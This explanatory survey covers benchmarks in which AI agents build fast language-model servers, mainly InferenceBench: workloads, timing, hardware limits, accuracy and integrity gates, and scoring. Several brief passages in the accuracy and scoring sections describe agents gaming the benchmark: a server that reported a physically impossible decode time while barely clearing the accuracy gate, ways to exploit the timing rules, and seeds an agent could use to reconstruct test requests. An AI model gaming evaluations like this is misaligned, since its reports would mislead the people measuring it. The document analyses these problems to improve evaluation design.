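# Benchmarks for AI agents' autonomous engineering of machine learning systems

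## Language-model serving and the benchmarks built on it

In benchmarks for the autonomous engineering of machine learning systems, an AI agent receives a model, some hardware, a workload and a time limit, and must produce a system that runs fast and still answers accurately. The main case is language-model serving, which means running a trained language model to answer requests from many users. The agent is itself a language model that can run commands and edit files without human help. Faster serving saves money because model providers pay by the hour for GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic. A server that handles twice as many requests per hour on the same GPUs halves the GPU cost of each request.

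### The path of a request

A request starts when a program sends a prompt to the server. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them all through the model in a stage called prefill. The GPU can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. At every layer, the model computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The server stores these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

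Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. In the next phase, decode, the model generates one token at a time, each dependent on all the tokens before it, and the cache grows by one entry per step. A decode step for a single user involves little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read the model's weights and the cache from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. The server normally streams the answer, sending each token as soon as it is generated.

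A user thus experiences two delays: the time to first token (TTFT), which depends mostly on prefill, and the time per output token (TPOT), which depends mostly on decode. The operator also cares about throughput, the number of requests the server completes per second. In *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete servers, the baseline is a plain server written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. It runs a Mistral model of 7 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With prompts of up to 8,192 tokens, this server took 840 milliseconds to produce the first token. In long answers, each further token took 41 milliseconds, or about five and a half minutes for 8,000 tokens. With up to 64 requests in progress at once, the server completed about eight requests per minute.

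### Ways to make a server faster

For production use, most engineers would start from a serving engine such as vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face's TGI rather than that plain server. These engines already include most of the known techniques.

Batching matters most for throughput, because the GPU can read the model's weights once and use them to advance many requests together. In continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every step, so a new request doesn't have to wait for the longest answer in the current batch to finish. Each request needs its own KV cache, however, so memory limits the batch size. vLLM divides the cache into small pages so that little memory is wasted. In *InferenceBench*, vLLM with default settings produced its first token only 1.25 times as fast as the PyTorch server when requests came one at a time, but its throughput under heavy load was almost 49 times as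 high. Batching is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

Prefix caching avoids repeated prefill: when a prompt begins with text the server has already processed, the server reuses the stored results for that part. The savings depend on the traffic. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every turn. The median prompt had 89,000 tokens, and most of each prompt repeated the previous turn.

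A long prompt can also delay other users, whose decode steps may stall while the GPU runs its prefill. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces that the server can process between or alongside decode steps. Disaggregation runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs.

Other techniques make the model's own computation cheaper:

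- Quantization stores the model's numbers, and sometimes the KV cache, in fewer bits (8 or 4 in place of 16, for example). The GPU then has less to read at every decode step, at some risk to accuracy.
- Speculative decoding uses a cheap method, often a much smaller model, to guess several tokens ahead. The full model checks the guesses in one pass and keeps those it accepts, which pays off when most guesses are right.
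- An attention backend is the code for attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones. Engines offer several, such as FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and their speed varies with the GPU and the workload.
- CUDA graphs record the long sequence of small GPU programs that makes up a decode step and replay it as a unit, which removes most of the delay of launching each program separately.

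In version 0.11.0, which *InferenceBench* used, a default installation of vLLM already includes continuous batching, the paged cache, fast attention code and CUDA graphs. An agent gets those gains just by installing the engine. For further gains, it has to use quantization or speculative decoding, or adjust the limits on how many requests and tokens a batch may hold.

### Agents, scaffolds and open-ended tasks

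A language model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and keeps it working. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) defines an agent as the two together and describes them as working in a loop. In each round, the scaffold shows the model the current state of the work, the model replies with a command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the result to what the model sees next. Scaffolds include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode, which is open-source and works with models from several companies.

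The choice of scaffold can change a model's score substantially. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran GLM 5.3 in two scaffolds on six tasks from across AI development. On an index where 1 equals the human-built reference systems, it scored 0.656 in Claude Code and 0.373 in Codex. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher in Codex (0.697) than in Claude Code (0.487). Each score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a ranking of models alone can mislead.

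A task is open-ended when the agent starts without a solution to refine, may use any method, and receives a numerical score with no pass mark. Fixing a known bug is not open-ended in this sense, since the program's tests either pass or fail. In *InferenceBench*, the agent gets no starter code. It may install an engine, write its own attention code or build a server from scratch, and its score is a speedup with no upper limit.

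An agent that is free to choose its method may do less engineering than expected, because it can download a finished product. Zhou and colleagues, comparing their benchmark with earlier ones, credit *InferenceBench* with substantial design freedom but not with independent implementation, which requires agents to build the core components themselves. In their own benchmark, as in that of Zhong and colleagues, agents have no internet access and start with a working but slow server that they must make fast.

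A related worry is that a benchmark may reward simple tuning even when it formally lets agents do anything. According to *InferenceBench*, agents in earlier tests tended to settle quickly on a remembered recipe and adjust a few numbers in it. If that is enough for a good score, an ordinary program that tries settings at random might do as well for much less money, and scores would be a poor measure of engineering skill. Researchers therefore have to measure whether agents do better than such a program.

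### What the agent may change

The benchmarks fall into four kinds according to what the agent may change: a trained model, a single GPU program, the code of an existing engine, or a whole server.

Some early benchmarks tested agents on model training. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model, and the strongest agent of the time earned a medal in 16.9% of them. RE-Bench, from the same year, compared agents with human experts on AI research engineering tasks. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of the MLE-bench competitions within the standard 24 hours, and in 76.0% within 48.

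Rank and colleagues tested agents on training language models rather than predictive models. The agents had ten hours and one H100 to train a small language model for a given test, with no starter code or training data. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' developers. Those figures are already out of date. In November, Zhou and colleagues tested a related task, training a coding agent with reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code practically matched a human-built recipe, with the two trained models solving 53.3% and 53.9% of the test problems.

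At the smallest scale, the agent or model writes a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a parallel computation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and Arora, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch workloads, and in early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in May 2026. The models could not run or revise their kernels, and the fastest correct one of five attempts counted. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch under the original rules, but only 0.88 times under stricter ones. Much of the drop occurred because the original rules timed PyTorch with a common hardware acceleration switched off, although a single line of code turns it on. A slow baseline can inflate the results of any benchmark that reports speedups. Some kernels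 also failed under the stricter rules because they gave correct answers only for the kind of numbers in the original test.

Patching the code of an existing engine falls between working on a kernel and working on a complete server. Zhong and colleagues list ISO-Bench, which compares agents' patches for vLLM and SGLang with those of experts; SWE-Serve, which tests new features within SGLang; and Φ-Bench, whose tasks range from completing a kernel to optimizing a whole system. *InferenceBench* (July 2026) and *ServerBench* (November 2026) cover whole servers. *ServerBench* scores a server by the value of the requests it answers on time, divided by its GPU cost in dollars.

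When an agent may change only one kernel, failures are easy to trace and tests cost little to run. Zhou and colleagues accept this but argue that, for strong agents, the restriction reduces AI development to tuning someone else's system and hides whatever the agent could have improved elsewhere. An agent working on a whole server can look for gains anywhere, but it is much harder to tell afterwards which decision made the difference.

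### Why serving makes a good test

Speed is easy to measure. A benchmark can give every agent the same requests on the same type of GPU, time the server, and use exam questions to check whether the model still answers as well as before. Mature engines also provide a standard of comparison that is independent of the benchmark's designers. The designers need to choose the requests carefully, though. Zhong and colleagues point out that when all requests have the same length and arrive in fixed groups, a very simple server does nearly as well as a production engine, so the techniques that real services depend on bring little benefit.

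Guessing at settings is also riskier in serving than in model training, where a poor setting usually yields a somewhat worse model that the agent can still submit. A server combines an engine, attention backend, number format, batch limits and memory allocation, and many combinations do not work at all. According to *InferenceBench*, a bad combination usually makes the server crash on launch, clash with the GPU's driver, or spend tens of minutes recompiling code. If an agent relies on a remembered configuration without checking it against the machine, any mismatch shows up at once. In the serving task of Zhou and colleagues, agents had twelve hours to build an engine for a model of 320 billion parameters. Two of the eleven agents beat SGLang, and six submitted servers that failed or that the evaluators rejected.

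People who follow AI progress want to know whether agents can do such work because agents that can build AI systems could speed up the development of their successors. Chan and colleagues proposed their benchmark as one measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) expect systems engineering to contribute less than the design of training algorithms, because hardware limits how much faster code can get, while every later training run can use a better algorithm.

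## The task, the workloads and the timing measurements

### A run from start to finish

In each run of *InferenceBench*, the agent gets the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one H100 with 80 GB of memory, and two hours. It works in a Linux container that has the GPU drivers, compilers, PyTorch and the model's weights, but no serving engine. The agent has internet access, and its root rights let it change anything in the container.

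The finished server must follow OpenAI's API format, which many language model clients use. One endpoint must list the available model, and another must accept chat messages and stream the answers. The same client can therefore test both a standard vLLM installation and a hand-written server.

The prompt casts the agent as a research scientist who specializes in fast inference. It states the goal of the run in a sentence or two and then lists possible optimizations:

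- the choice of engine (vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM or a custom server)
- runtime settings, such as cache allocation and batch limits
- quantization
- lower-level changes, such as CUDA graphs and other attention backends

The task is therefore somewhat less open than "no starter code" suggests, since the agent does not have to think of quantization by itself. It still has to find out which of these techniques help, and with what values. The list of engines leaves out TGI, though the prompt says its suggestions are not exhaustive. The agent may quantize the model but may not replace it with another one, forward requests to an outside service, or ask the user for help.

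The agent has an evaluation script that sends requests to the server, reports the speeds and runs a short accuracy test. The prompt recommends the script's quick mode during development and full evaluations for final comparisons. The difference matters most when answers are long, as in the decode scenario, where the workload is 64 answers of about 7,400 tokens each, generated one after another. vLLM with default settings took about 18 milliseconds per token, so a full pass would take about two hours and twenty minutes, longer than the whole run. Even the fastest server found by a parameter search would need about twenty minutes, so the agent has to make most of its decisions on small samples.

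The prompt requires the agent to leave the server running at the deadline, along with a script, start_server.sh, that launches it. According to the *InferenceBench* repository, the benchmark then shuts down the agent's server, runs the script in a fresh container, and scores only this second launch. Any change the agent made by hand to the running process is lost unless the script repeats it.

Agents often stop before the time is up because language models tend to write a closing message once the task seems done. In *InferenceBench*, a small program around each scaffold restarts the agent whenever it stops early, until two hours have passed. For Claude Code, the program calls the scaffold's "continue" command. For OpenCode, it resumes the same session with a message that gives the remaining minutes and tells the agent to carry on without asking for feedback. Codex CLI runs follow the same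 rule. The restarts give the agent the full two hours, but it can spend them repeatedly checking that its server still works.

In the published runs, from April 2026, OpenCode was at version 1.14.19, Codex CLI at 0.125.0 and Claude Code at 2.1.114. Internal prompts and retry rules may change from one release of such a program to the next, so later releases may give different results with the same models.

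### Four workloads

Each run has one of four scenarios. Three of them concentrate on a single kind of speed, and the fourth combines all three.

| Scenario | Prompt, tokens | Answer, tokens | Requests | In progress at once | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefill | up to 8,192 | up to 1,024 | 128 | 1 | TTFT |
| B: decode | up to 1,024 | up to 8,192 | 64 | 1 | TPOT |
| C: throughput | up to 1,024 | up to 1,024 | 256, sent three times | up to 64 | requests per second |
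| D: all three | up to 4,096 | up to 2,048 | 96 | 4 | combined score |

The lengths in the table are maximums. For each request, the benchmark picks the prompt and answer lengths at random between 80% and 100% of the maximum. It also makes the model ignore its end-of-answer signal and generate the required number of tokens. Without this rule, a server could finish sooner just because its answers were shorter.

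Scenario A measures only the time to the first token, but the server still generates the rest of every answer. At vLLM's default speed, the rest takes about 17 seconds per request, while the first token takes less than one second, so measuring prefill properly is also slow.

In Scenario C, the client sends the same 256 requests in three patterns. In the burst pattern, all requests are waiting from the start, with at most 64 in progress at a time. In the Poisson pattern, requests arrive at random moments, as they would from independent users, at an average of 32 per second, with at most 32 in progress. In the constant pattern, requests arrive at even intervals, 16 per second, with at most 16 in progress. The result is the geometric mean of the three throughputs (the cube root of their product), so a 10% gain in any pattern raises the result by the same amount.

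The arrival times probably matter less than they seem to in this design. A request in Scenario C takes several seconds even on a very fast server, so all the places fill up about a second after the start. After that, whatever the arrival pattern, a new request can begin only when an old one ends. The three patterns then amount to tests with 64, 32 and 16 simultaneous requests of similar length. Zhong and colleagues' objection that uniform workloads leave little use for production techniques partly applies here.

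The prompts are natural text from *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents such as novels, legal texts, financial reports and code repositories. *LongBench v2* excludes documents shorter than 8,192 words. Since an English word usually takes at least one token, hardly any complete document can fit into a prompt of 8,192 tokens, let alone one of 1,024. *InferenceBench* truncates the end of any text that is too long, so most prompts must be the openings of documents. The answers to these requests need not be correct, because a separate set of exam questions tests accuracy.

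Natural text is still better than random tokens for measuring speed. The speedup from speculative decoding, for instance, depends on how well a fast method can predict the next words. But the forced answer length may distort measurements of this technique, because a model that has to keep writing long after its natural ending may start to repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict.

Each run uses two random seeds, which are numbers that fix all the random choices, to discourage agents from fitting their servers to particular requests. The development seed determines the requests and exam questions that the agent can use while it works, and the evaluation seed determines those used to score it. Every agent gets the same three pairs of seeds in each scenario, and the benchmark stores the requests so that all agents and baselines receive the same input. With 15 agents, four scenarios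 and three pairs of seeds, there are 180 runs.

The separation is less strict than it sounds. If each of the 503 questions supplies one prompt, two independent draws of 256 will have about half their documents in common. The *InferenceBench* repository also publicly lists the three pairs (21 and 1337, 248 and 428, 999 and 777), so a future agent with internet access could use them to reconstruct the scored requests.

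### From timestamps to a score

The client records when it sends a request, when the first piece of text arrives, and when the answer ends. *InferenceBench* calculates four quantities from these times, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer:

- TTFT = arrival of the first token − sending of the request
- TPOT = (end of the answer − arrival of the first token) / (*n* − 1)
- throughput = completed requests / seconds from the start to the end of the test
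- Scenario D score = cube root of (1/TTFT × 1/TPOT × throughput)

TPOT divides by *n* − 1 because the first token belongs to prefill, so the measured interval covers only the remaining tokens. In the Scenario D score, TTFT and TPOT are averages over all requests, in seconds. The client uses the value of *n* that the server reports and counts the tokens itself only when the server reports none. It stops timing TTFT as soon as it receives any text from the server. A server designed to cheat could exploit both rules, which is one reason the benchmark has a separate integrity gate.

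Suppose a server in Scenario D takes 0.1 seconds to produce the first token and 10 milliseconds for each further token, and completes 0.216 requests per second. The product is 10 × 100 × 0.216 = 216, and the score is its cube root, 6.

Throughput rises almost in step with decode speed, because nearly all of a request's time goes into decode when four requests are in progress and answers are about 1,840 tokens long. Halving TPOT therefore roughly doubles two of the score's three factors and raises the score by about 59%, while halving TTFT raises it by only about 26%. An agent optimizing for the "balanced" scenario should work on decode first.

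The published score is a speedup over the baseline PyTorch server. For TTFT and TPOT, it is the baseline's time divided by the new time; for throughput and the combined score, it is the new value divided by the baseline's. The baseline values are 840 milliseconds in Scenario A, 41 milliseconds in B, 0.132 requests per second in C, and 1.68 in D. The server in the example above, with a combined score of 6, would have a speedup of about 3.6×.

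The PyTorch server loads the model in 16-bit precision with Hugging Face's Transformers library. It generates each answer in a background thread and sends each token to the client as soon as it is ready. This server is slow, but it serves as the same baseline for every agent.

### What the hardware permits

These speeds are limited by how fast the GPU can read its memory and how fast it can calculate. According to NVIDIA, the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists its peak arithmetic speed as 989 trillion operations per second for ordinary 16-bit models and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. (NVIDIA's table shows figures twice as high, which apply only to models with half their weights set to zero in a regular pattern.) At 16 bits, the GPU can therefore carry out about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

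*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts decode for a single user at one to two operations per byte, far fewer than a GPU needs to reach its peak arithmetic speed. Prefill processes thousands of tokens with each weight it reads and can come close to that peak. Batching brings decode nearer to it, but even a batch of 64 requests performs only about 64 operations per byte of weights, and memory remains the bottleneck.

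**Decode.** The weights file in Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* has 14.5 GB. Since each decode step reads the weights and the KV cache once, Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, writes the minimum time per token as

(size of the weights + size of the KV cache) / memory bandwidth

For the weights alone, this gives 14.5 GB / 3.35 TB/s, or about 4.3 milliseconds. The model's cache takes up 128 KB per token, so halfway through a typical Scenario B answer it holds about 0.6 GB and adds 0.2 milliseconds. The limit is then about 4.5 milliseconds at 16 bits. If the server stores both weights and cache at 8 bits, it reads half as much data and the limit falls to about 2.3 milliseconds.

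Chen also measured how close plain PyTorch comes to this limit. With the same Mistral model on an H100, one user and 2,048 tokens of context, it took 18 milliseconds per token, about a quarter of the possible speed. Launch delays account for part of the gap, since a similar model ran 1.26 times as fast with CUDA graphs.

The benchmark's baseline takes 41 milliseconds per token, more than twice Chen's figure for plain PyTorch. The way the baseline server hands over each token may be the cause. Longer texts do not explain the difference, since Chen's time hardly changed at 8,192 tokens of context. vLLM with default settings took about 18 milliseconds in Scenario B, so its 2.25× speedup over the baseline only makes it about as fast as Chen's plain PyTorch.

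The model has about 7.25 billion weights (14.5 GB at two bytes each), and prefill uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. A prompt of 8,192 tokens therefore requires 2 × 7.25 billion × 8,192, or about 119 trillion operations, which take 120 milliseconds at the H100's full 16-bit speed. Attention adds roughly a seventh, but the average prompt in Scenario A is a tenth shorter than the maximum, so 120 milliseconds is a fair estimate for the average prompt. At the H100's full 8-bit speed, prefill would take about 60 milliseconds.

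The same reasoning gives limits for the other two scenarios. The limits assume that the server produces one token per request each time it reads the weights and spends no time on anything else. In the table, speedups over the PyTorch baseline are in brackets. The last two columns show the results *InferenceBench* reports for vLLM with default settings and for the best parameter search with any engine.

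| Scenario | Limit at 16 bits | Limit at 8 bits | Default vLLM | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: TTFT | 120 ms (7×) | 60 ms (14×) | 670 ms (1.25×) | 166 ms (5.1×) |
| B: TPOT | 4.5 ms (9×) | 2.3 ms (18×) | 18 ms (2.25×) | 2.7 ms (15.2×) |
| C: requests per second | 5.5 (42×) | 11 (84×) | 6.4 (48.7×) | 11.7 (89×) |
| D: combined score | 11.5 (7×) | 23 (14×) | 3.3 (1.96×) | 10.2 (6.1×) |

In Scenarios A, B and D, default vLLM is far below the limits, so an agent has plenty of room to improve on it. The search result in B is faster than any server could be if it used 16-bit weights and generated one token at a time, so it must rely on quantization, speculative decoding or both.

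The calculation does not match the measured throughput in Scenario C. With 64 requests in progress, prompts and answers together fill at most 17 GB of cache, so everything fits easily in the GPU's memory and the number of simultaneous requests limits throughput. With 16, 32 and 64 requests in progress, memory speed allows about 3.3, 5.7 and 8.9 completed requests per second, a geometric mean of 5.5. Including the time for prefill would lower this estimate. Yet default vLLM reached 6.4 requests per second and default SGLang 6.7, although neither engine quantizes a 16-bit model unless configured to.

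Either the answers were shorter than specified, or more requests ran at once than the stated maximums allow. The baseline suggests shorter answers. At 41 milliseconds per token, the PyTorch server needs 38 seconds for a typical answer, or 0.026 requests per second if it handles one request at a time. It achieved five times that rate in Scenario C, which is a lot for a server without proper batching. The best search result, 89×, came from TGI. *InferenceBench* names vLLM and SGLang as engines that support the forced answer length, but not TGI. If TGI's answers ended naturally, it did less work per request than the other engines. It could also have reached 89× with full-length answers by using 4-bit weights, but only if it used almost all of the memory bandwidth.

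Comparisons between engines are therefore less certain in Scenario C than in the other scenarios. Comparisons within one engine are more reliable, provided that the benchmark treated all of that engine's runs alike.

The main score, which *InferenceBench* describes as "naturally unbounded", has no set maximum and rises with every further speedup. The speedup from any given method is still limited, because the baseline is fixed and the GPU needs a minimum time to do the work. Agents can raise this limit in two ways. Using 4-bit weights cuts the amount the GPU must read to a quarter, but increases the risk of failing the accuracy test. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the GPU reads the weights. Neither method changes the limit's order of magnitude by much. Using both, with three accepted tokens per reading, would reduce TPOT to about 0.4 milliseconds, a speedup of roughly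 100×. A speedup in the thousands would mean that the server had skipped work or distorted the timing measurement.

The ceilings also differ so much between scenarios that speedups can't be compared directly across them. A 5× speedup in Scenario A requires prefill to run close to the 16-bit limit. In Scenario C, a server with the same speedup would still be about ten times slower than vLLM with its default settings.

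## How accuracy checks and failed runs enter the score

An agent can make a server faster by damaging the model, for example by storing its weights in too few bits or leaving out some of its layers. *InferenceBench* therefore counts a speedup only if the server passes an accuracy test (the quality gate) and an inspection for cheating (the integrity gate). A run that fails still receives a score, and the choice of that score strongly affects the ranking.

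### The quality gate

The accuracy test uses 500 questions from *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice exam in many academic disciplines with ten options per question. The server uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so its answers do not depend on random draws. To pass, the server must get at least 95% as many correct answers as the PyTorch baseline on the same questions.

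The benchmark searches each response for the words "the answer is" followed by a letter, then for a letter standing alone, and finally for the last capital from A to J anywhere in the text. If it finds none of these, it marks the answer wrong. *MMLU-Pro* instead picks a random option, which would give even a server that returned nothing a score of about 10%.

In one published case, the baseline answered 128 of the 500 questions correctly, and a server needed at least 95% of that, or 122 correct answers. Guessing gives about 50, so only about 78 of the baseline's correct answers reflect knowledge. A server that guessed on 38 questions and ran the model properly on the other 462 would get about 122. The submitted server got 122. It also reported a decode time of 6.4 nanoseconds per token, which is physically impossible, and only the integrity gate rejected it.

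The allowed loss of six answers is small compared with the noise in such a test. Two engines running the same weights round their arithmetic differently, and a tiny difference can change the model's answer. In one run, an agent measured 28% accuracy on a plain vLLM server in the quick test, against 25.5% for the baseline. That gap is about twice the allowed loss of 1.3 percentage points. If a harmless change flipped the result on 50 of the 500 questions, each as likely to become right as wrong, the server would have a net loss of seven or more answers, and fail, about one time in six.

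### Damage that short questions do not reveal

Exam questions are short, and the answer is a letter, perhaps after some reasoning. The speed test uses prompts and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. A server could therefore keep its exam score even if it discarded the oldest part of every long prompt, or if its text deteriorated after a few thousand tokens. Quantizing the KV cache is a legitimate technique, but it carries a similar risk because a long text draws on many more stored results than an exam question does.

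Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with inputs of 64,000 tokens or more and with answers of a few hundred tokens. Earlier studies rarely went beyond 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, and mostly found little loss of accuracy. In the longer tests, two 8-bit methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and three 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The worst 4-bit method, a format from the bitsandbytes library, lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 points on one retrieval task but did not lower Qwen 2.5 72B's. The prompt in *InferenceBench* lists bitsandbytes among the methods an agent may try.

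These results apply only partly to *InferenceBench*. The losses grew with input length, and the benchmark's longest prompts are about 8,000 tokens, far short of 64,000. The answers in Scenario B, at about 7,400 tokens, are more than ten times as long as those Mekala and colleagues typically tested, so their results are of little use for judging losses there. The top-ranked agent mostly used 8-bit weights, so its servers are unlikely to have serious hidden losses of accuracy. A future agent that relied on 4-bit weights would need a better accuracy test.

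Zhong and colleagues use a broader accuracy check. They test the server on held-out questions, compare its continuations with the original model's, and check that its answers stop naturally and that it processes complete prompts. They note that short or isolated tests rarely run the code that speculative decoding, reuse of stored results and custom scheduling add to a server.

### Moving the threshold

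The ranking of agents depends little on the choice of a 95% threshold. *InferenceBench* rescored its 180 runs with eight thresholds between 60% and 97%. At every threshold up to 95%, the same 117 runs passed both gates and no agent changed rank. At 97%, one more run failed, and no agent moved by more than one place.

Twenty-three runs completed the exam but scored below 95% of the baseline. None of them would have passed with a 60% threshold, so each either scored below 60% or would have failed the integrity gate anyway. With a baseline of 128 correct answers, 60% is 77, which is not far above guessing. These servers were mostly broken rather than slightly degraded. The noise described above seems to have mattered little in practice, since hardly any runs scored near the 95% threshold.

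Rescoring old runs cannot show how the agents would have acted under a different threshold, because they could check during a run whether they passed and chose their settings accordingly. Under a threshold of 80%, some might have tried more aggressive quantization and gained speed. Rescoring also cannot show whether multiple-choice questions are the right test, since every threshold applies to the same 500 answers.

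### From twelve runs to one number

Each agent has twelve runs, three in each of four scenarios. *InferenceBench* takes the arithmetic mean of the three speedups in each scenario, then the geometric mean of the four results. A run that fails a gate or leaves no working server counts as 1×, the speed of the PyTorch baseline. The reasoning is that a fast configuration is no more useful to an operator than the baseline if the agent fails to deliver it.

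Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code 2.1.114, had the highest aggregate in the April 2026 runs. Its speedups were 3.47× for prefill, 12.03× for decode, 33.93× for throughput and 3.01× for the combined scenario:

(3.47 × 12.03 × 33.93 × 3.01)^(1/4) = 4,263^(1/4) ≈ 8.08

An arithmetic mean would have been 13.1×, and almost two thirds of that would have come from throughput, where even default vLLM reaches 49×. With the geometric mean, doubling the result in any scenario raises the aggregate by the same 19%.

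The table shows how a failure affects the score of a made-up agent whose working servers all reach 12× in one scenario. The last column assumes that the agent's results in the other three scenarios stay the same.

| Working servers out of three | Mean for the scenario | Change in the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12× | none |
| 2 | (12 + 12 + 1) / 3 = 8.3× | −9% |
| 1 | (12 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4.7× | −21% |
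| 0 | 1× | −46% |

A scenario's score holds up fairly well if one of its three runs is good, but failing all three greatly lowers the aggregate. GPT-5.2 Codex, in Codex CLI 0.125.0, failed all six of its decode and throughput runs and finished 14th with 1.55×. If it had submitted default vLLM in those runs, its aggregate would have been about 5.0×, enough for sixth place.

Scores can fall below 1×. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.77× for prefill, with a standard error of 0.23. Two runs at 1.00× and one at about 0.31× would produce these figures, so the agent apparently lost points for a valid server that was slower than the baseline, while a broken server would have scored higher. According to a copy of the project's website, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Inference Optimization by AI Agents*, such slow servers also count as 1×, but the published 0.77× is inconsistent with that rule.

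Other benchmarks penalize failure more severely. Chi and colleagues score submissions on a graded scale from 0 to 1 and give zero to any that contains no trained model. Zhong and colleagues give no score at all to a system that fails verification. A zero would be awkward in a geometric mean because one scenario at zero makes the whole mean zero.

The 1× rule also makes the ranking depend on the baseline. If every run succeeded, a slower baseline would raise every agent's geometric mean speedup by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But a failed run stays at 1× whatever the baseline is, so the slow PyTorch baseline penalizes failures more than a faster one would. If default vLLM had been the baseline, Sonnet 4.6 would have an aggregate of 2.0× and GPT-5.2 Codex 1.2× to 1.3×, shrinking Sonnet's fivefold lead to less than twofold. In the throughput scenario, a broken server would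 have scored higher than every agent's average, since none of those averages reached the speed of default vLLM.

Three runs per scenario also leave wide margins of error. Sonnet 4.6's 8.08× has a standard error of 1.10, and second-place GLM-5's 6.20× has a standard error of 1.48. The difference between them is about as large as its own standard error, so repeating the runs could reverse the order.

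### Thresholds and trade-offs

If an accuracy gate is set at 122 correct answers, a server gets full credit for its speed at 122 and none at 121. Accuracy above the gate doesn't raise the score, so an agent optimizing only for its score should trade as much accuracy for speed as the gate allows.

The alternative is to combine speed and accuracy in one number, but then the designers have to decide how much extra speed makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Suppose one server runs at 10× the baseline's speed with 96% of its accuracy, and another runs at 8× with no loss of accuracy. If the score is speed times relative accuracy, the faster server scores higher, 9.6 to 8. If relative accuracy is first raised to the sixth power, the slower one scores higher, 8 to 7.8. Both formulas are defensible, and users with different needs would choose differently.

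Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) show in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* how much such a choice can affect a ranking. They combined solution quality and cost into a single score for models on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests. When they raised the exchange rate between the two from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs in the ranking swapped places. A gate is crude, but it requires choosing only one number, and that number hardly affected the outcome in the *InferenceBench* runs.

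### The delivered server and the agent's ability

The aggregate score measures what an operator can expect from a single unattended run. It poorly reflects the best an agent can do, because an agent may find an excellent configuration and then break its server in the last ten minutes. *InferenceBench* acknowledges this and describes its table as a ranking of usefulness in autonomous deployment, not of the models' intrinsic strength.

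It also calculates an aggregate from the best of each agent's three submissions in each scenario. This raises Sonnet 4.6 from 8.08× to 10.69× and GPT-5.4 from 5.08× to 6.95×. The top three agents stay in the same order, but GPT-5.3 Codex at high reasoning effort drops from fourth place to seventh. A best-seen score also counts servers that the agent measured during a run but did not submit.

Which figure is more useful depends on how people use the agent. A company that can run the agent three times and test the results will keep the best server, so the best of three is more useful. If nobody checks the work, the score has to count failures. A high best result is also informative for forecasting what agents may soon be able to do, even if many runs fail, because better scaffolds or instructions may remove the failures without a better model.

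### Graded credit on a logarithmic scale

Dong and colleagues propose a scoring rule that keeps the gate but changes how speed counts. A run that fails the gate scores 0. For any other run, the score is

log(speedup over the baseline) / log(reference speedup over the baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. The reference should be close to the best known solution. A server as fast as the baseline thus scores 0, and one as fast as the reference scores 1.

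The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so only the ratio to the baseline may matter. Successive improvements should also add up, so doubling the speed and then tripling it should earn the same credit as a sixfold gain. Only multiples of the logarithm are continuous and meet both requirements. The maximum of 3 is a convention that prevents one task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up existing software, the expert solution to one task was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a maximum, that task would have supplied a third of the total score.

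Their main evidence comes from ALE-Bench. Under pass/fail scoring, where a solution passed if it beat the median human contestant, the ten best models were statistically indistinguishable. Graded scores divided them into three groups. Graded scores did not help on MLE-bench, because its medals already separated the best models. *InferenceBench* has used graded scores for speed from the start, so the proposal would mainly change how it weighs scenarios and failures.

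As an approximate illustration, the best parameter search in each scenario can serve as the reference, with the formula applied to the published averages:

| Scenario | Reference | Sonnet 4.6 | Score | Default vLLM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefill | 5.06× | 3.47× | 0.77 | 1.25× | 0.14 |
| B: decode | 15.23× | 12.03× | 0.91 | 2.25× | 0.30 |
| C: throughput | 89.00× | 33.93× | 0.79 | 48.69× | 0.87 |
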